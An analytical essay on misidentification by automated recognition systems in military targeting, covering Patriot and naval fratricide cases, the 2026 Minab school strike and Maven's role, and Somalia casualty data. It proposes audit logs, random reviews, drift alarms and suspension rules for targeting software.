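During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had only seconds to decide whether to trust a machine's classification. CNA describes how a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003. The fighter was one of two returning from a mission over Baghdad, and an American early-warning aircraft had reported both as friendly. The Patriot system was tracking them, but it did not connect its tracks with that report and listed both as unknown. It then misclassified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending.

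The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot. The operator had not examined the track information before giving the order or monitored the available information that identified the aircraft as friendly. A glance at the fighter's speed and altitude might also have shown that it was not behaving like a ballistic missile. But the battery was there to defend against chemical attacks that Iraq had explicitly threatened, so the operator had reason to fear any delay.

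Ten days earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked communications that would have given it a wider picture of air traffic. The board thought the classification rules were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might fire.

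In both cases, the crews expected any missile coming towards them to be Iraqi, so when the object was wrongly classified as a missile, they also took it to be Iraqi.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired on everything the system identified as a missile would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

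### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator had accidentally misused a control for requesting identification signals and received a reply, in a code used by F-14s, from an Iranian military aircraft on the runway at Bandar Abbas. The crew attributed the reply to the airliner. As the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, they then tracked what they believed was an F-14 at an altitude entirely different from the correct one shown by their equipment.

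The official investigation called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people fit the evidence to the events they expect. The ship had received a warning of a possible attack around the Fourth of July and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Only seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and its destruction.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion because, they say, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. That description is a little too simple, because the misleading F-14 reply had also come through the ship's equipment. The crew had machine evidence for both identifications and believed the evidence that fitted an attack. A higher confidence score might not have changed their minds, but a line showing the aircraft's altitude over time would have been harder to misread.

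In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship had identified the returning jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable, and some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

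A missing friendly reply is much weaker evidence that a contact is hostile when the equipment is faulty. Suppose enemy missiles never reply, and the starting odds that a contact is a missile are 1 to 20. If the ship receives replies from 99% of friendly aircraft, silence multiplies those odds by 100, which makes the probability of a missile 83%. If a fault means it receives only half of the replies, silence just doubles the odds, and the probability is 9%. A crew that does not know about the fault will therefore be far too confident that a silent contact is a missile, even if it reasons perfectly.

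The crew also had little chance to practise with the rest of the carrier group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's mission. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a Navy investigation that found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The investigators still held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. They added that action at several levels could have prevented the incident.

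### Friendly fire in the Iran war

The war with Iran has produced at least two more cases. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters at the start of March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The War Zone relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which would make this a pilot's mistake rather than a missile battery's.

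On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16, whose pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon was replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term is less specific, since it could also describe an attack on a civilian truck.

These cases show that modern forces with expensive identification equipment still attack their own side. Officials didn't mention recognition software in either announcement, so it is unclear whether machine confidence misled anyone.

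### Why checking the same image adds little

Many rules rely on a person approving each attack. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that this may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. One reason is lack of time, but even a reviewer with plenty of time can repeat the software's mistake.

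In the opening example, the software declared 220 vehicles to be launchers and was right about 180 and wrong about 40. Suppose a reviewer normally approves 90% of real launchers and 10% of other vehicles. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, the reviewer will reject 36 of the 40 false alarms. But those 40 are the other vehicles that the software rated most like launchers, and they may well fool a person looking at the same image. The table shows the results if the reviewer approves 60% of them, or sees the software's label first and becomes more likely to approve every vehicle.

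| Review (invented rates) | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Independent mistakes | 162 | 4 | 98% |
| Same image, similar mistakes | 162 | 24 | 87% |
| Same image, label seen first | 176 | 32 | 85% |

In the last row, a person has approved every target, but precision has risen by only three percentage points.

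A force can make the mistakes more independent by giving the reviewer different evidence, such as a view from another angle, an intercepted signal or a recent report from someone nearby. It should also ask reviewers to record what they think the vehicle is before they see the software's answer, and have someone look again if the two answers disagree. Kahn and colleagues had participants answer first in their experiment so they could measure how much the advice changed people's minds, and the same order would work as a procedure for parked vehicles.

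Asking a second person does not guarantee independent evidence either. In March 2003, two American pilots near Basra saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who wrongly said that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

### Ways to show confidence

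Designers can present the same uncertain identification in several ways:

| Display | Example | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "0.95" | Staff can compare it with a threshold and check it against later results | It looks like the probability of a launcher, even if nobody has corrected it for the district |
| Category | "Probable launcher" | Quick to read | It hides differences within a category and exaggerates those at its edges |
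| Evidence | "Possible launch rails at rear" | The analyst can check it against the image | It can direct attention only to features that support the software's answer |
| Alternative class | "Launcher or fuel truck" | It gives the analyst a specific mistake to look for | The true class may be missing from the list |

Showing an operator only a raw score is poor practice. In the earlier district, where a score of 0.95 means a 9% to 50% chance of a launcher, "between one and five in ten vehicles with this score here are launchers" would be clearer. This wording should help, but as with the dots in the headset experiment, a sensible format may not improve decisions.

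Categories suit air defence, where a crew may have time to read only one word. They should include "unknown", and the display should warn when faulty equipment might explain a missing friendly reply. A category such as "ballistic missile" is dangerous if it makes a doubtful track look the same as a certain one.

For a parked vehicle, the alternative class is probably the most useful addition. An analyst who sees "launcher or fuel truck" can look for a hose or a tank, which would count against an attack. The display should show evidence for both possibilities, because highlighting only the launch rails would encourage the confirmation bias that misled the task force in Syria. Designers also have to test whether the highlighted features affect the score.

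None of the experiments described here compared all four displays in targeting, so a force should test them on its own crews. The tests should include wrong declarations with high scores, to measure how often crews approve them. A display that speeds up correct approvals but increases wrong ones may be worse than showing no score.

The doubts also have to reach the person who authorises the attack. In February 2010, analysts watching drone video of three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, told the drone's crew that children were present. The analysts had no direct link to the American troops on the ground, and the crew often gave those troops more threatening descriptions than the analysts had given. The troops never learned that the analysts had reported children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, killing or injuring 23 civilians.

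## How to audit identifications after use

Investigators of the Uruzgan attack could work out who had reported that children were present and who never heard about them. When recognition software helps to choose a target, auditors need a similar record of the software's part in the decision. They also need to find out what the weapon hit, which is usually harder.

### What to record

Auditors need seven facts about each target that the staff considered:

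| What to record | What auditors can do with it |
|---|---|
| The input, with its date | See what the reviewer saw, and notice old data |
| The model version | Find every other target that the same version proposed |
| The score | Compare scores with outcomes |
| The threshold, and who set it | Find out whether anyone lowered it, and when |
| The time the reviewer spent | Find approvals too quick to have involved a check |
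| The evidence the reviewer consulted | Distinguish a second source from a second look at the same image |
| Later proof of what the weapon hit | Calculate how often the identifications were wrong |

With the original image and the model version, auditors can run the software again and check whether it produces the recorded score. A target from a stored list may have no score. In that case, the record should give the date of the entry, the last person to verify it, the evidence that person used, and any objection or warning that somebody overrode.

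A dated log of thresholds could settle existing disputes, such as whether Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days without targets. The claim that they did rests mainly on one officer's account.

Review time alone doesn't show how carefully a reviewer checked a target. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in open desert, and an image can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else. But if a unit approves houses as targets as quickly as it approves tanks, it probably isn't checking who lives in them.

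Storage is not an obstacle, since a gigabyte of data for each of the 13,000 strikes on Iran would fit on one large hard drive. The software examines far more objects than a force attacks, so the staff could keep data on a random sample of those that nobody attacked.

### Why proof of what a strike hit is scarce

Usually, nobody follows up on a vehicle that the staff decide to spare. If the threshold is 0.9, the staff may eventually learn from strikes how many vehicles scoring above 0.9 were launchers, but not how many of those scoring 0.8 were. They therefore can't tell how many launchers they missed. A force could estimate this by having a drone follow a small random sample of spared vehicles when one is free.

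Records of who a strike killed are often wrong in one direction, because the attacker may count the dead as enemies. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes and 50 hit the wrong target. If staff record the dead as fighters in 40 of those cases, the error rate appears to be 1% when it is really 5%. An overconfident recogniser would then look much better calibrated than it is, and engineers who retrained it on those records would teach it to repeat the mistakes.

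US Africa Command's record in Somalia shows how little official counts can establish. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* tallied 14 strikes in early 2025 in which the command said it had killed about 76 combatants and no civilians. Even if one strike in ten harmed civilians, 14 strikes would harm none about 23% of the time, so a clean record that short proves little. Later that year the command stopped publishing casualty estimates. It had acknowledged 106 more strikes in 2026 by 3 December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

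The command's internal reviews do not remove the doubt. The Intercept (2019) obtained the command's assessment of an August 2018 strike that the command said had killed four terrorists. Reviewers rejected the claim of civilian deaths as "non-credible", but the reporters thought the assessment raised serious questions about who had died.

Assessment from the air can also miss a misidentification. The first two stages of a US battle damage assessment establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. If the staff mistook a house for a command post, the assessment can still record a complete success.

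The same software may help generate targets and assess strike damage. Defense One (2026) lists both among the Maven Smart System's core functions. If a vision model mistakes a truck for a launcher, a similar model may well classify the wreck as a destroyed launcher. Somebody using other evidence should therefore judge what was hit.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The evidence points to an American Tomahawk cruise missile. US planners believed the building belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel armed force.

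The Minab school had once been part of the base. Satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but in 2016 they showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws largely on CNN's reporting. The school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

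In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them, but commanders never saw it because the analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, though the story probably began at Bloomberg, which received the reply from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

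The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. Old technology may not fully explain the error, though. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the fence and the separate entrance should already have been visible, and somebody misread the image or did not look closely.

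The planners also had a late chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. US doctrine has an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started target vetting.

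Counts of the dead run from 155 to 182:

- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.
- Other Iranian official figures range from 155 to more than 175.
- A UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded.

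Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of the names to details on body bags and caskets. The counts differ little relative to the toll, and in every count most of the dead were children.

### Whether the software was to blame

Early reports blamed people and old data. CNN's first account of the preliminary findings, carried in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, said Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts who study satellite photographs and build target lists years in advance. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned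 up the school.

Later reports described a larger role for the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is very likely right about the final decision, but that doesn't show how closely anyone checked the recommendation.

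These accounts are compatible. Maven draws on military databases to generate targets, so an entry from the 2010s could have led it to recommend the site in 2026. An officer might then have taken the recommendation as new evidence for the entry, although it was based on that entry. Opinio Juris objects to the public debate over whether "an AI system" made the mistake, because the software was one part of a larger targeting process.

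Sources for several news organisations describe the stale entry and the unseen note, so these are the best-supported parts of the story. It is plausible that Maven made the recommendation, but the public evidence for this comes mainly from Bloomberg. The Pentagon has not said what Maven displayed about the site, whether it attached a score, or how long anyone looked at it. The records in the first table would show all of this.

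Staff could have used software to catch the error, but only if they had already suspected something. Albergotti writes that people usually review planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer-vision check that compares satellite images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab. A check that depends on a person's suspicion will miss the cases where it would help most, which are those where old information looks normal.

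### What the Pentagon has withheld and changed

The first two stages of the damage assessment were finished within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites three sources who told CNN that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

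A general from outside Central Command carried out a separate investigation and gave it to the command in April. A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have. The official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That is believable, given the history of the entry, but it does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interview findings. According to the sources, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes.

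Kaine asked in July how analysts report concerns about a target, what happens after they do, and who still had to approve the investigation. The investigation's findings were still unpublished in late October. President Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, went somewhat further and testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

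Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have nevertheless made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and strengthened the review of planned targets before a strike.

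These changes address the failure at Minab, with the large exception that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. A wrong entry can therefore remain after someone has flagged it, and another planner may use it later.

No published test shows how many wrong entries the new checks catch. A force could easily run one by relabeling 300 known schools and clinics as military sites in a copy of the database, then counting how many Maven flags. It would also need to count the correct entries Maven flags, because staff who see hundreds of needless warnings will start to ignore them.

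### Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether software makes misidentification more or less common. The casualty monitor Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question for Somalia in November 2026, in a study by Namir Shabibi that Airwars published as *Maven's dawn* and The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The reporter Katrina Manson had found, for her book *Project Maven*, that the military introduced the programme's vision software at a Somali airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

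| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

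The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven to one in five, but the numbers are so small that this could easily be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The near-certainty rule no longer applied to strikes there, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. The military also increased its use of private contractors at around the same time. Even without Maven, any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

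Shabibi acknowledges these factors and fairly concludes only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures neither show that Maven caused the rise nor support the claim that it protected civilians. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If it did so for every strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

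Manson's book also reports that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contained no accuracy figures.

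### The vehicle at Barisha

The study also describes an attack in Syria in which Maven's part is unusually clear. One night in October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

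One of the men inside, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and damaged his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the result.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven's detection was correct, because there was a vehicle there. The mistake came later, when somebody treated a moving vehicle near a raid as a threat. Higher detection accuracy would not have prevented that mistake and might lead to more such attacks, since a force can only fire at vehicles it has noticed. An audit would have to record what the commander knew about the vehicle beyond its presence.

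### Certainty before a strike and proof after it

The burden of proof tends to reverse after a strike. Before a strike, the Pentagon's manual requires commanders to presume that people are civilians unless information indicates otherwise. Afterward, survivors or monitors have to persuade the military that the dead were civilians. The official count of civilian deaths may therefore leave out someone of unknown status, even though the law may have protected that person until the strike.

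The US-led coalition against Islamic State reported the civilian casualties it judged "more likely than not" to have occurred. This standard can hide every mistaken identification. Suppose a force kills 100 people, each of whom had a 0.9 probability of being a lawful target. About ten of them would be civilians. If no new evidence appears, a reviewer who assesses each case separately will conclude every time that the person was probably a fighter, and the official count of civilian deaths will be zero.

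Official totals seem to depend heavily on whether outsiders can produce evidence. Airwars calculated that the United States had conceded 3% of the most conservative estimate of civilian harm in the battle for Deir Ezzor, in eastern Syria, compared with more than a third of the alleged casualties in Mosul. Better access to Mosul may explain part of that gap. Local sources alleged that a strike on 18 March 2019 killed at least 160 civilians. Coalition reviewers twice rejected reports of civilian deaths in that strike and reopened the case only after widespread press coverage.

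More recent figures show a similar pattern. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's total of 153 for 2025 leaves out the people killed on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. More than 140 of the 153 died in two strikes in Yemen, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). All the other operations in the total would then account for at most 12 deaths. Those two strikes may have caused almost all the harm, but smaller incidents are also easier to overlook.

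A force has good reasons not to accept every claim of civilian deaths, since an armed group can invent them and relatives may not know or say that a dead man was a fighter. A commander who faces punishment is entitled to strong proof, but a force that wants to know its error rate has no reason to apply the same standard. It should publish separate counts of the dead it believes were fighters, those it believes were civilians, and those it could not identify. It should also add up the chance of error that staff recorded before each strike, which in the example would give an expected ten civilian deaths.

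A strike can follow the rules and still rest on a wrong identification. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, but found that the strike had complied with standard procedures, according to reporting supported by the Pulitzer Center (2023). If that finding was right, the procedures needed examining.

### Random reviews and alarms

Most reviews begin with a complaint or a news story, so they cover the strikes that attracted attention. A random sample avoids this bias. If a force picked 300 of 13,000 strikes at random and reviewers found no wrong targets, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target.

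Reviewers would fail to resolve some cases. Suppose they settle 240 of the 300 and find six wrong targets. The error rate is 2.5% among the settled cases, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 22% in the whole sample, depending on the other 60. Reporting only the 2.5% would be misleading, especially since strikes that nobody can investigate on the ground may be the ones that went worst. Even so, a random review could catch many errors without a visit, as at Minab, where public websites and old satellite images would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

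Drift alarms take less work because they do not need proof of what each object was. Engineers track the share of objects that the software identifies, the spread of its scores and how often reviewers reject its answers. Suppose the software normally identifies 2% of 10,000 vehicles a day as launchers, or about 200. With only random variation, the daily number would usually stay between about 160 and 240, so 400 in a day should prompt a check. Real limits need to be wider, because vehicles in one convoy tend to get similar scores.

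The alarm does not show what triggered it. The enemy may have moved more launchers into the district, or snow may be making trucks look like launchers. The alarm also misses errors that were there from the start, including every wrong entry in an old database. An alarm based on the age of the evidence is useful for catching those errors.

At Minab, the platform reportedly displayed an alarm about an old entry, and commanders bypassed it. An old entry should therefore block a planned strike until somebody verifies it again. If a commander overrides the block in an emergency, the system should record the commander's name and reason. This rule might have delayed some strikes on the first day of the war, but the naval base at Minab was a fixed target.

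### Who can see the logs

Good records are of little use if the command that made the mistake controls them. Central Command held the Minab report for months, and by July members of Congress had not received the material they had repeatedly demanded. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account. The Associated Press reported, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military almost immediately had evidence that a strike had hit the school site.

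Commands have a real reason to keep logs secret, because a log can reveal which sensors and informants a force relies on. Auditors with security clearances can solve most of this problem. They should work outside the chain of command, and the system should automatically send them a copy of each record so that nobody can alter or withhold it after a bad strike. They could then publish error rates and causes without revealing the underlying intelligence.

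Independence can put auditors at risk. Cohen recounts that the White House was furious in 2025 when a DIA assessment, also a third-stage review, contradicted Trump's claim that strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job. Analysts may therefore hesitate to volunteer for the next review, so the law should require it and protect the people who write it.

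### Suspending a system after a grave error

The most developed public proposal is Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). He wants credible evidence of grave civilian harm to trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. He borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service exceeds an agreed number of failures. The ICRC has also recommended reviewing operations afterward, and retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

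A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack. But as Hudson points out, it would not automatically pause a system after a disaster.

Suspending Maven alone might not have helped after Minab, because planners could have kept drawing targets from the same database. The first suspension should have covered every target with intelligence as old as the school's. A good rule would therefore cover the data source, the approval process and the software, and lift the suspension on each once investigators had cleared it.

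One grave error does not prove that a system is worse than its limit, because a large campaign will include some errors even at a very low rate. A rule could require a short pause after a single very harmful strike, while investigators look for a cause that might recur, and a longer suspension if errors became too frequent to attribute to chance. If a system's true error rate were exactly at a limit of 1 in 1,000, four or more wrong targets in 1,000 strikes would happen only about 2% of the time.

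Military objections to an automatic pause justify exempting immediate self-defence and setting a standard of evidence for the trigger. An air defence battery under attack cannot stop using its recogniser, and an enemy could stage an incident to switch off a system. Staff would also have to fall back on slower methods that might be less accurate. These objections carry little weight for planned strikes on buildings, where the usual drawback of a pause is delay.

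The incentive to deny mistakes is a more serious problem. If a command loses its best software when it admits civilian deaths, its reviewers will have another reason to reject claims. Outside auditors should therefore decide whether the evidence is credible.

### Fewer people to do the work

The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who might carry out these reviews. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for more thorough planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm fell from ten people to one.

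Current and former officials told ProPublica, which published Allam's article, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. They may be right, but Minab is less clear than it seems, because the wrong entry was in the database for the whole life of the programme and the staff did not catch it. Mapping the civilians around each target shortly before the war would have given them a much better chance of catching it.

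If a proper review of one strike takes one person three working days, reviewing a random sample of 300 strikes takes 900 working days. That is about four years of work for one person, or about four months for a team of ten.
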